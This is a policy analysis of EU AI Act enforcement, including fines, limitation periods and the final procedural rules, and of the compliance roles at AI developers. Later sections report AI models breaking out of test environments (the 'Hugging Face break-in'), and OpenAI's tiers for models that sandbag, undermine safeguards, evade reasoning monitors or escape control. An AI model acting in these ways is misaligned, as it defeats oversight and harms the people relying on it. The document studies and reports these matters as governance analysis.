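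After the preliminary findings, the provider can ask for access to the Commission's file. The provider then receives every document that the findings mention, with other people's secrets redacted. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names can see the file unredacted, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents even from them. The developer's own researchers may never see parts of the evidence, even if they understand the model better than anyone else. A developer would want to find an outside technical adviser early, because people with the right knowledge are scarce and many work for its competitors.

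If a developer does not identify the business secrets in the documents it supplies when the Commission asks, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. The developer has one week to object if the Commission plans to disclose something the developer has marked as secret. CCIA Europe considered a week too short when many documents are in dispute. Staff would save time later by marking secrets when they first write a document.

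If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. It can reopen them if corrective measures do not work, if the provider breaks a binding commitment, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Other grounds are possible, so a closed case gives limited certainty. The developer should keep the whole file and assign someone to check that it is meeting its commitments.

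The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the day the conduct took place or, if it continued, from the day it stopped. Any investigative step, including an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period. The overall limit is ten years, excluding time spent in court.

Suppose a breach ends on 1 March 2027. The Commission has until 1 March 2032. If it sends a request for information on 1 February 2032, it gains another five years, until 1 February 2037. Further requests could then add only one more month. Evidence from 2027 may still matter a decade later, when most of the people who ran the tests will have left, so the archive should include the software needed to run the old model.

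*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October draft under which six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing fines, again with a ten-year limit.

### What changed after the March draft

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describe the draft in detail. The main differences are these:

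| Subject | March draft | Final regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Purpose of access | No test of necessity, according to BSA | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Employee-level access | On the list of possible access | Still on the list, with wording that allows more |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Provider may have to "disable and remove" them | Provider may have to "disable" them |
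| Experts' interests | No declaration | Declaration of interest |
| Objections to an expert | No formal route | Reasoned observations |
| Live data through an API | Commission decides the method | Commission may first invite proposals from the provider |
| Reopening a case | "At any time" | Phrase removed, but the list of reasons is still open-ended |

The industry mostly won procedural changes. CCIA Europe asked for four weeks to answer preliminary findings, or up to two months in complex cases, and got three weeks. The Commission tied access more clearly to the purpose of the evaluation, as the associations wanted, but kept every intrusive form of access they opposed. A risk team's practical preparations are therefore much the same as under the draft.

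The Commission included the declarations of interest that Uuk wanted, but it did not add a rule protecting the identity of companies that complain about a provider. Such a company may depend on the provider's model and fear losing access to it. Without the rule, the Office may receive fewer tips from downstream companies.

### How large a fine can be

The 3% limit on fines applies to worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion:

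3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The maximum is therefore €600 million, 40 times the €15 million alternative. The turnover-based amount equals €15 million at a turnover of €500 million. Below that turnover, the €15 million maximum applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30% of it. Because the calculation uses turnover rather than profit, a developer that loses money gets no reduction in the maximum.

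The same maximum fine applies whether a provider breaks the Act's rules for models, fails to answer a request for information properly, ignores a corrective measure or refuses access for an inspection. A provider that refuses an inspection therefore risks as large a fine as for the breach inspectors were looking for. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to provide information or access, but Article 101 contains no such provision.

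These figures are ceilings. The Commission must show intent or negligence, consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and keep the fine proportionate. A company with a €20 billion turnover that gave inspectors access two weeks late, and then cooperated, should pay far less than the €600 million maximum. Nobody can say how much less, because there are no earlier fines to compare. An appeal carries some risk, since the EU Court of Justice can increase a fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

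When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. Article 101 does not state how much these commitments count, or that they always reduce the fine. The natural reading is that a signatory that followed the Code but still fell short of its obligations deserves some leniency. A company that signed the Code and then ignored it has a much weaker case for leniency, and its signature could even be evidence that it knew what good practice required. To benefit, a developer would need records showing that it kept its commitments. Non-signatories such as Meta have no Code commitments for the Commission to consider.

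Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally build up until a company complies. Uuk pointed out in April that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set out grounds, a procedure or a maximum for them. The final regulation mentions them again without supplying any of these, so it is doubtful whether the Commission can use them against model providers.

### Enforcement by December 2026

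By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any inspections under Article 92, corrective measures under Article 93, fines, or proceedings that could lead to fines. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that Euronews reported in October had not publicly led to any of these. The Office seems to be preparing for inspections, however. Mätzler notes that its new lead scientific adviser's job includes supporting model testing.

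An inspection could have taken place without the public knowing. Uuk had asked for a requirement to publish a summary of each evaluation, but the Commission did not include this requirement in the regulation.

Four months without a public case is not unusual. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X and other large platforms soon after their duties began. None of those early cases led to a fine in the first year.

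## The jobs and reporting lines developers have created

Someone inside each company has to write the reports for the AI Office, answer its requests and prepare for inspections. Commitment 8 of the Code's safety chapter covers part of this by requiring signatories to decide who is responsible for systemic risk. Developers have also advertised jobs for lawyers, compliance staff and policy specialists who deal with regulators. These advertisements show what a company was looking for, but not whether it filled the post or what work the new employee does.

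### What Commitment 8 requires

Under Measure 8.1, a signatory must define four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, across all levels of the company. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also describes one arrangement that counts as fulfilling the measure:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the Code's arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
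| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, and the managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk work, checking it and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who is not responsible for research or product development |
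| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

Banks organise risk management in much the same way. The people whose work creates a risk are responsible for managing it, a second group, which compliance staff call the "second line", checks them, and auditors check both. The second line has to be separate from the people it checks because, at an AI developer, a head of research who wants to launch on time has a reason to read a borderline test result generously.

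A frontier-risk team's place is less clear. The owners manage the assessment process, but the executive who monitors them is responsible for conducting risk assessments. If the risk team reports to the head of research, the company may have to move it, or have someone outside research repeat or check its assessments. A company can also divide the responsibilities differently and argue that the arrangement suits its structure. Smaller companies have simpler options, such as giving oversight mainly to one board member.

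Measure 8.2 requires the board to check whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk team that has to wait for the product teams to finish using the computers may not complete its tests before a launch.

Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture." One possible sign it lists is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. Others are that the company acts on internal reports, reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year, and does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks.

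Commitment 8 does not require a company to name a contact person for the AI Office. Developers have had to decide for themselves who deals with the Office, and most of the public evidence of what they decided is in their job advertisements.

### Four jobs that are easily confused

Suppose the AI Office asks a developer whether outside evaluators could test a model with its safeguards switched off. Four people at the company might have an interest in the question:

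- The **technical risk lead** knows the answer, or knows whose logs contain it.
- The **regulatory counsel** works out what the law obliges the company to provide and turns the risk lead's account into a reply.
- The **compliance officer** checks that the company has a procedure for giving evaluators access, that staff followed it, and that the reply is consistent with what the company has told other regulators.
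- The **public-policy specialist** usually has no part in the reply, but may spend the same week trying to persuade the Commission to change the rules on evaluators.

Policy staff are the easiest to mistake for supervisory contacts because they also talk to officials often. Anthropic wanted its policy counsel for Europe, the Middle East and Africa to have experience of advocacy at EU or national level and of drafting policy positions. In Paris, it advertised for a day-to-day contact for the French government who would also work closely with the public-sector sales team. Working with sales would be awkward for someone who also had to answer a regulator's questions about safety.

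Job titles can also mislead. OpenAI's *Regulatory Operations Analyst* in Dublin resolves difficult user issues, including copyright takedowns and compliance complaints, rather than dealing with the AI Office.

### Anthropic's posts in Dublin

By early July 2025, a month before the EU duties began to apply, Anthropic was advertising for a *Regulatory Programs Manager* to run compliance programmes for AI regulation, privacy, content moderation, online safety and copyright, at a salary of €190,000–200,000. The job included keeping compliance documents, performing risk assessments and coordinating replies to regulators' inquiries, audits and investigations. Applicants needed expertise in two of four areas of law, so someone who knew privacy and copyright but had never worked on AI regulation could qualify. Anthropic did not say whom the manager would report to.

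The jobs became more specialised in spring 2026, when Anthropic advertised two further posts in Dublin. The better paid, *Regulatory Counsel, Content & Frontier AI Regulation*, was for a lawyer and offered €280,000–350,000. The counsel would deal with European regulators, including the AI Office, on notifications, structured dialogues, requests for information and codes of practice. They would also turn the company's positions on frontier AI into submissions and bring regulators' expectations "back into our substantive work". For example, if the AI Office told the counsel that five samples per test were too few, the counsel would have to make sure the people running the tests knew.

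However, the job is mainly in online-content law. The counsel would be Anthropic's global lawyer for the EU's Digital Services Act and the British and Australian online safety laws. On the AI Act, the counsel would work with a separate "Frontier AI Regulatory Counsel", who presumably leads. Anthropic is also inconsistent about the post's authority. In the introduction, the counsel leads "non-contentious" contact with regulators, meaning anything short of a legal dispute, but in the list of duties the counsel only supports it. The company again gave no reporting line.

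The other post was a compliance officer at €200,000–255,000, reporting to the Head of Integrity & Compliance. According to Anthropic's *AI Compliance Officer* advertisement, the officer would build and run the company's compliance programme for frontier AI regulation worldwide, with a small team later. The officer would also keep a log of contacts with regulators and help coordinate the company's responses. Because much supervisory dialogue takes place in calls and meetings, the log may be the company's best evidence two years later of what it told the AI Office and when.

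The officer would also test the company's controls, which are routine checks meant to prevent or catch mistakes. One control might be that nobody releases a model until its Model Report is ready. To test it, the officer could check whether the reports for the last five launches were ready before the release dates. Other duties include preparing for audits and inspections, reviewing documents before they go to regulators, and reporting regularly to the Board.

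This is plainly a second-line job, and Anthropic uses that term for some of the controls. But it probably does not fill the monitoring role in Commitment 8 by itself, because the Code gives that role to an executive. The Head of Integrity & Compliance might qualify, as might the Responsible Scaling Officer if that person does not also run research or products.

The compliance officer would work closely with the Responsible Scaling team but would not need to be a technical expert. Familiarity with how developers evaluate AI systems, "even from a non-technical background", is only a preferred qualification. An officer with no more expertise than that could confirm that an evaluation took place and that the right person approved it, but would struggle to judge whether it was any good.

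Anthropic's *AI Compliance Officer* (2026) listing had a posting date of 12 August, ten days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Anthropic may still have been looking for its first officer, or it may have hired one and wanted another.

On 23 August, Anthropic advertised for a fourth specialist in Dublin, a safety and security lawyer. According to Anthropic's *Safety & Security Counsel, EMEA* (2026), the lawyer would advise on misuse, threat investigations and testing arrangements, and would be a first legal contact during incidents. That includes working out whether the company has to notify anyone. The lawyer would need to hear about incidents early, because Measure 9.3 of the Code normally gives a signatory five days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted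 critical infrastructure.

The advertisement appeared less than four weeks after Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins. The disclosure may have prompted it, but a company whose models can find security flaws had reasons to hire such a lawyer anyway.

### OpenAI's Irish company

OpenAI describes its arrangement in sections 6 and 7 of the Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. Its board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". An American company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with California's law.

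OpenAI's Legal function, together with other departments, runs the process for updating the framework. It also determines which updates the framework needs to remain state-of-the-art. This is an unusual task for lawyers, since judging whether a method for testing biological risks is still state-of-the-art takes a biologist, or at least someone who runs such tests. Legal's view of changes in the law or the technology also influences the yearly assessment of the framework.

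The following may propose an update:

- the Safety Advisory Group
- the Head of Safety Systems
- the Head of Preparedness
- the Chief Information Security Officer
- the Chief Compliance Officer
- the General Counsel
- executive leadership

Risk staff have a fair say, because the Head of Preparedness and the Safety Advisory Group are both on the list. A researcher who thinks a threshold is wrong would have to persuade one of these people. The Irish board is not on the list, but it receives material updates for oversight, as does the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

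The public summary clearly assigns only one of the four responsibilities in Commitment 8, which is oversight. It mentions legal and compliance reviews, and the job titles above suggest who might own or monitor the risks, but the summary does not match people to the Code's roles. Measure 1.1 requires the full Framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility, so the AI Office should have more detail.

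In one version of OpenAI's posting for a senior EU lawyer, the lawyer reports to the Associate General Counsel for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. That post was in Dublin, and its holder would help found the regional legal team, according to OpenAI's *Associate General Counsel, EMEA* listing.

OpenAI also wanted a "primary legal expert" on the EU AI Act in San Francisco. Its advertisement for a *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* offers $330,000–366,000 and requires a licence to practise law in California but not in Europe. The lawyer would support contact with regulators "as needed". Putting the expert near the engineers makes more sense if the work is mostly about changing products than if it is mostly about talking to regulators in Brussels, nine time zones away.

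### What an Irish board can decide about a Californian model

OpenAI Ireland Limited puts the models on the EU market, so its directors should at least be able to refuse a release. They could ask for evidence before a European launch, delay the launch, or withdraw a model from sale in the EU. They also have good reason to ask questions, because the Commission would address its demands and any fine to the provider.

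It is hard to see how OpenAI's directors in Ireland could stop a training run in San Francisco, demand another month of testing, or prevent researchers there from using a risky model internally. The public framework gives the Irish board no power over these decisions. The parent board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the leadership's decision on a release, according to a late-2025 comparison of company frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, but OpenAI describes no such power for the Irish directors.

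A subsidiary's board also depends on its parent for information, and the parent can normally replace the directors. The Irish board is still more than a formality, because its directors have legal duties to their own company, and overruling them on a safety question would leave damaging records that the Commission could find. But OpenAI's framework does not state whether the directors see a Model Report before launch, or how long they have to review it. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the directors oversee the risk work or are only told about it.

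The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows where the arrangement is weakest. The Commission asked about tests of models inside the company. The provider is Irish, but the people who designed the test environment presumably work for the American company, and their evidence has to go through the Irish one before it reaches the AI Office. The Office would do well to ask the Irish directors what they knew about internal testing before July.

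### The authorised representative

Under Article 54 of the AI Act, providers based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate before they place a model on the market there. Providers of free, openly released models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

The representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties under Articles 53 and 55. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release and give the AI Office information on a reasoned request. The mandate must let the Office contact the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider. The representative can be a subsidiary or an outside firm such as Prighter, whose lawyer described the first requests for information.

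A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaching its duties under the Act must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. An outside firm with many clients might well do this to protect itself, but a subsidiary would find it much harder to end a mandate from its parent company.

OpenAI does not seem to need a representative for its systemic-risk models, because it names an Irish company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the provider. This makes a European company fully responsible to the AI Office, which is better than a representative in most respects. But the Irish company's directors have no duty under Article 54 to resign and report the company. Anthropic's Dublin advertisements do not identify its EU provider or a representative. Mistral AI does not need a representative because it is a French company.

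### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Mistral

The clearest example of a technical risk lead is a job Google DeepMind advertised as *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind*, where "FSF" stands for Frontier Safety Framework. The scientist would lead a team that models severe risks, helps set the framework's thresholds and judges whether safeguards have reduced a risk enough for release. The scientist would also write the company's external safety reports and represent the risk assessment programme in launch decisions and outside the company. The advertisement does not mention the EU.

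Two policy jobs at Google DeepMind connect this work to regulators. *Governance Manager, Frontier AI Safety and Policy, DeepMind* describes the manager as a "critical bridge" between regulatory developments and the internal safety and security teams. *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind* (2026), posted on 4 July, advertises a more senior job with similar duties, plus round tables with policymakers. Both managers would turn new standards into launch practice and shape the company's positions on what the rules should be. Each job therefore combines some of the compliance and policy work that Anthropic's advertisements separate.

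Google DeepMind's *Product Counsel, AI Regulatory, DeepMind* (2026) describes a separate legal job, for a lawyer in California who advises on launches and prepares for new laws. Another Google DeepMind copy of the posting lists the EU AI Act among the laws applicants should know, along with EU rules on privacy and large platforms.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models for release. A separate AGI Futures Council, which includes board members of Alphabet, Google's parent, advises on long-term risks. The Future of Life Institute's comparison, partly based on an older version of the framework, instead lists several safety and compliance councils. These documents do not make clear which body, if any, Google treats as the overseer under Commitment 8.

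In 2024, Microsoft advertised for a regulatory lawyer in Brussels to work in its Office of Responsible AI. The lawyer would lead replies to regulators' inquiries, oversee the collection of accurate information for them and build relationships with new AI regulators. Responding to Article 91 requests now involves very similar work. Microsoft's *Director – Responsible AI* advertisement describes a counterpart on the product side, a "central business owner" who works with the Office of Responsible AI when new laws require changes. The two jobs resemble the Code's split between owning a risk and monitoring it, although Microsoft does not describe them that way.

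Mistral AI has looked for a lawyer to be the closest compliance adviser to its product, engineering and public affairs teams. Its Paris-based public affairs lead role combined advocacy, support for compliance work and help with public-sector sales. Smaller companies often give one person several jobs, but this makes it harder for an official to tell whether that person is answering a question or making a pitch.

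| Post | Location | Annual salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, regulatory counsel | Dublin | €280,000–350,000 |
| Anthropic, compliance officer | Dublin | €200,000–255,000 |
| Anthropic, regulatory programmes | Dublin | €190,000–200,000 |
| OpenAI, compliance counsel | San Francisco | $330,000–366,000 |
| Google DeepMind, product counsel | Mountain View | $316,000–383,000, across two US ranges |
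| Google DeepMind, technical risk lead | London | $207,000–300,000 (US range) |
| Google DeepMind, senior policy manager | London or Washington | $228,000–248,000 (US range) |
| Google DeepMind, policy manager | Not given | $188,000–205,000 (US range) |

Lawyers have the highest salaries. At DeepMind, the lawyer's salary range starts above the top of the range for the scientist who leads risk modelling. Bonuses and shares could change the comparison, and lawyers with ten years' experience are expensive everywhere. Still, pay is one of the few public signs of how a company spends the resources covered by Measure 8.2.

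### Amazon, Meta and xAI

The evidence for Meta and xAI comes from the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 summary of their published frameworks. xAI's framework designated "risk owners", who were also responsible for reducing the risks they owned. The institute found no body that monitored or oversaw these owners, and no internal or external audit. xAI signed the safety chapter, so unless it has since filled these gaps, or described other arrangements to the AI Office in confidence, it has a problem complying with Commitment 8.

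Meta's framework had a leadership team decide whether to release a model but did not make clear who was on the team. It also included no audit function. Meta has not signed the Code, so Commitment 8 does not bind it, but it still has to prove its compliance in some other way, and an unidentified leadership team is a weak basis for doing that.

Amazon has signed the whole Code, but the comparison does not cover it, so it gives no indication of how Amazon divides these responsibilities.

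### Whether the AI Act created these jobs

One of the well-paid posts in Dublin, OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, EU*, exists largely because of the AI Act. The advertisement gives the lawyer an "immediate focus" on how much legal work implementing the Act would take. The listing came down on 1 April 2025, four months before the duties for general-purpose models began.

That example also weakens a common argument against the Act's influence, that many of the jobs came before enforcement. The Act became law in August 2024, after years of public negotiation, and a sensible company hires before a deadline. Early jobs such as Microsoft's Brussels post (2024) and Anthropic's Regulatory Programs Manager (before August 2025) therefore count against the Act's influence only if they had some other purpose.

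Anthropic's first hire in Dublin, in 2024, was a privacy lawyer, according to its *Associate General Counsel, EU Privacy* posting. The company also wanted the lawyer to have some background in AI. The 2026 Regulatory Counsel is mostly a content lawyer, and may handle requests for information under the Digital Services Act as well as the AI Act.

Laws outside the EU create similar work. A job board's summary of Anthropic's *Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation* role describes an American lawyer who would be paid $335,000–385,000 and be responsible for safety frameworks, model documentation and incident reporting under US rules. California's law, instead of the AI Act, could also explain changes in the risk work itself. Anthropic would probably have wanted an AI compliance officer even without the AI Act, but it might have based the job somewhere other than Dublin.

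These companies are also growing quickly, so they would hire more lawyers under almost any rules. OpenAI's careers page at one point listed 817 openings, from robotics engineering to advertising sales, and one of them was for a Legal Program Manager in regulatory compliance. One such job among hundreds is weak evidence that a particular law is changing the company.

The AI Act is least responsible for the technical jobs. Google DeepMind was already recruiting researchers in 2024 to evaluate dangerous capabilities and help build the Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI formed its Preparedness team even earlier. Most likely, the Act directly created some legal work, added to compliance jobs that several laws would have produced anyway, and had little to do with why risk teams exist.

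### When lawyers hold the contact with the regulator

Judging by Anthropic's job advertisements, a lawyer would usually speak to the AI Office, a compliance officer would keep the record, and risk researchers would mostly supply material. This arrangement has advantages, because a careless sentence in a formal reply can lead to a fine, and a researcher may not know that the company told an American regulator something slightly different last month. Lawyers are used to deadlines, and they know when a question goes further than the law allows. They also usually work outside the research department, so they do not depend on the head of research for promotion.

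The drawback of having a lawyer answer the EU AI Office's questions is that the lawyer did not do the work. In a July recruitment call, the EU AI Office (2026) describes its staff as engaging directly with frontier AI providers. Suppose one of its technical specialists asks why a model's score on a hacking test fell between two versions. A researcher might reply at once that the new version refused more tasks, and mention that the same thing had happened on two other tests. A lawyer would have to take the question away and might bring back a correct answer about the first test only, so the official would not know to ask about the other two.

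Information can also get lost in the other direction. The counsel's advertisement lists six departments to work with, including Safeguards and Security, but omits the Responsible Scaling team, which the compliance officer's advertisement includes. So if the AI Office tells the counsel that it finds a threshold too high, the message may have to go through the compliance officer or the other AI lawyer to reach the people who maintain the thresholds.

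Putting lawyers in charge is a less effective way to keep documents secret in the EU than in the United States, though people sometimes worry that companies do it for that reason. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU Court of Justice held that legal privilege does not protect a company's exchanges with its in-house lawyers in Commission competition cases. Nobody has tested whether the same rule applies under the AI Act. A more ordinary danger is that lawyers edit a finding until it is safe to send but no longer very informative.

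DeepMind's advertisement suggests a different arrangement, in which the scientist who leads the risk assessment also writes the external reports. But it does not mention the AI Office, so Google may still have a lawyer deal with the Office.

Developers can involve both lawyers and risk researchers. A lawyer could handle formal requests, where exact wording matters most, and a risk researcher could join the informal calls, with authority to answer technical questions on the spot. The lawyer would have to accept hearing some answers at the same time as the regulator.

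## Whether the EU rules have changed what risk teams assess

Developers have advertised for lawyers to deal with the AI Office, but that does not mean the people testing the models do anything differently.

### What counts as a change of priority

A risk team changes its priorities when it moves staff or computing power to a different risk, runs different tests, or applies different conditions before a release. For example, a team of 20 might move three people from biological weapons to manipulation. Adding a chapter on manipulation to its Framework is not a change of priority if the same 20 people carry on as before.

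A developer that sets a written threshold, such as a promise to withhold any model above a certain level of hacking ability, has added a release condition. But outsiders can't tell whether the promise will affect a release until a model comes close to that level. It seems fair to count a threshold as a change in what risk teams assess once the company has tested a model against it.

### How a regulator's questions could redirect the work

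The argument that supervision changes priorities has four steps:

1. The AI Office asks about particular risks.
2. A weak answer costs the company something.
3. The people who receive the questions can redirect the work.
4. The company would not have done that work anyway.

The Code singles out four risks, and the AI Office's August requests added specific safety questions. None of the publicly known questions is about manipulation, so the only visible pressure to assess that risk comes from the Code.

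Weak answers are costly on paper, because they can lead to a fine. So far, though, they have mostly led to more questions.

It is unclear whether the people who receive the AI Office's questions can change what risk teams assess. At OpenAI, the Legal function can decide that the public framework needs a new chapter, but nothing in that framework lets it assign researchers or computing power. If a lawyer can answer a question by describing existing tests, nobody has to run new ones. The Office probably has the most influence where a company has no tests to describe, because the company must then either do some work or admit the gap.

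The hardest step to check is whether the company would have done the work anyway. The best available method is to compare what developers published before and after the Code, then look for other causes of any differences.

### Harmful manipulation at OpenAI

Manipulation is the best test case because OpenAI stopped tracking it as a severe risk shortly before the EU required signatories to assess it. OpenAI's 2023 rules barred the release of any model still graded high for persuasion after safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, removed that condition and tracked only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

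A risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy to be on OpenAI's new list. "Severe" meant death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and also left them off its second list, which was for risks that needed more research. It would deal with them through its usage rules, which ban political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations.

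Omitting persuasion was defensible given those criteria, because governments ran propaganda campaigns long before AI and a campaign rarely kills thousands of people. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

When OpenAI dropped persuasion, the Code's public third draft already listed manipulation among the risks that companies would have to assess. The company therefore probably would not have brought the subject back on its own 13 months later.

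OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back as one of four risk categories in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. It defines the category as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which is almost the same phrase as in the Code, so the Code is very probably why OpenAI included it.

The entry on manipulation contains little sign of new work, however. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that it is in the early stages of developing a way to assess the risk. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories and divides each into three tiers, but does neither for manipulation. OpenAI still writes that "this risk tier" may change substantially, which could be a drafting slip or a reference to a tier in the confidential version.

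OpenAI argues that measures such as monitoring after release may be better suited to addressing manipulation than tests before release. The argument has merit because an influence operation needs many accounts, an audience and time, and testing single conversations reveals little about these. Usage records can show a real campaign. But monitoring begins only once people are exposed, so it cannot help the company decide whether to release the model.

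The Code's rules on tiers and on assessment before release also cover manipulation, so this choice is not open under the Code either. Unless the confidential Framework contains more, OpenAI falls short of the Code on manipulation.

The EU rules almost certainly changed OpenAI's document, but there is no public sign that they changed its release conditions. They may have changed some of its research. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, so presumably someone there is working on it, possibly because of the Code. The monitoring is not new, since OpenAI was already investigating influence operations in 2025.

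### Manipulation at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind went further than OpenAI, changing its testing as well as its written framework. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework had no threshold for manipulation. The September 2025 version added one for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In November 2025, Google reported that it had tested Gemini 3 Pro against this threshold and that the model had not reached it.

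It is less certain why Google added the threshold. It did so less than two months after signing the Code, so the Code may have prompted it. But Google said the threshold built on its own research, and its researchers had published a paper on persuasive AI in April 2024, more than a year before the final Code. Most likely, the research supplied the tests and the Code gave Google a reason to make them official that autumn. If so, this is the best public example of the EU rules affecting what a risk team tests, though Google might have added the threshold a little later without the rules.

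Anthropic has published less about manipulation. Before the Code, it acknowledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but considered persuasion too poorly understood for a firm commitment. When it announced a compliance framework for California's AI law in December 2025, it mentioned cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, but not manipulation. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic must also cover manipulation in the Framework it sends to the AI Office, but outsiders can't see whether that part describes real tests.

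### Loss of control, outside evaluators and model weights

OpenAI's documents of April 2025 and May 2026 also allow a comparison on other subjects:

| Subject | April 2025 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking, and biological and chemical weapons | "High" and "critical" thresholds | Almost the same thresholds, as tiers 2 and 3, with a lower tier added |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | On the list for further research | Part of a wider weapons category, still under research |
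| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked; deception and autonomy on the research list | Three tiers covering autonomy and deception, mostly exploratory |
| Outside evaluators | Used if OpenAI sees a need and they are available | OpenAI "may" use them |
| Model weights | Security standard tied to capability | List of security measures |

The EU rules made almost no visible difference to what risk teams assess for hacking and weapons. OpenAI, for example, still defines its most dangerous hacking tier as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It wrote that threshold three months before the Commission published the Code.

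The assessment of loss of control changed more. In 2025, OpenAI listed the possibility that a model would deliberately underperform in tests or undermine its own safeguards as a research topic. By 2026 it had defined tiers for such behaviour. A tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, including by systems that monitor its written reasoning. At tier 3, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is escaping human control. Enforcing these tiers could lead OpenAI to hold back a model on grounds that its older framework stated less directly. But OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

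All three companies had already addressed the subject. Anthropic had promised that if its models became able to automate much of its research, it would explain how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals. Google DeepMind had included deceptive models in its framework since February 2025. In April 2025, 15 months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had warned that models able to bypass test environments or monitoring could undermine its ability to track every other risk.

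The Code has had almost no visible effect on what OpenAI says publicly about outside evaluators. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes an early stage when three developers only intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing a network of outside experts who tried to make its models misbehave. Two months later it promised independent evaluations where it saw a need and they were feasible. In 2026, OpenAI wrote only that it "may solicit" expert input, even though the Code had by then made independent evaluation the normal requirement. OpenAI's practice may be better than its wording, and the AI Office would be able to tell from the Model Reports.

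OpenAI's table of security measures for protecting model weights uses nearly the same four headings, in the same order, as the Code's security appendix. The measures include encryption, approval by more than one person, and certificates such as ISO 27001, which business customers often ask for. Developers also have a commercial reason to guard weights that were expensive to produce. Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before the Code was final.

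The same section shows why a published framework is poor evidence of practice. Less than two months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that its models run in isolated environments "with restricted egress by default", meaning outgoing connections are limited.

### California's law and US government testing

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework since 1 January 2026. The law turned some of the companies' earlier promises into legal obligations, as the website TensorFeed points out. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than a possible EU fine.

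Parts of OpenAI's joint framework for the EU and California laws come from the California law. In the 2025 document, severe harm started at thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2026 document includes harm from a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same figures California uses. Although the new definition covers much smaller harms, the thresholds for hacking and weapons stayed almost the same, so it does not seem to have changed what the company tests for.

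OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines a phrase from the Code, about humans being unable to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model, with a part of California's law about conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The public framework's limited coverage of internal models also follows California's law, which specifically requires developers to address models that get around oversight inside the company.

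California's law also requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and protect unreleased weights. Nobody can separate the two laws' effects on these subjects, or on loss of control, by reading the frameworks. The effects are easier to separate for manipulation, because California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it.

State law in California may soon have more influence on outside evaluation. In September 2026, OpenAI announced support for two state bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. If the bills pass, a developer that hires more evaluators in 2027 could be responding to California law rather than the EU rules.

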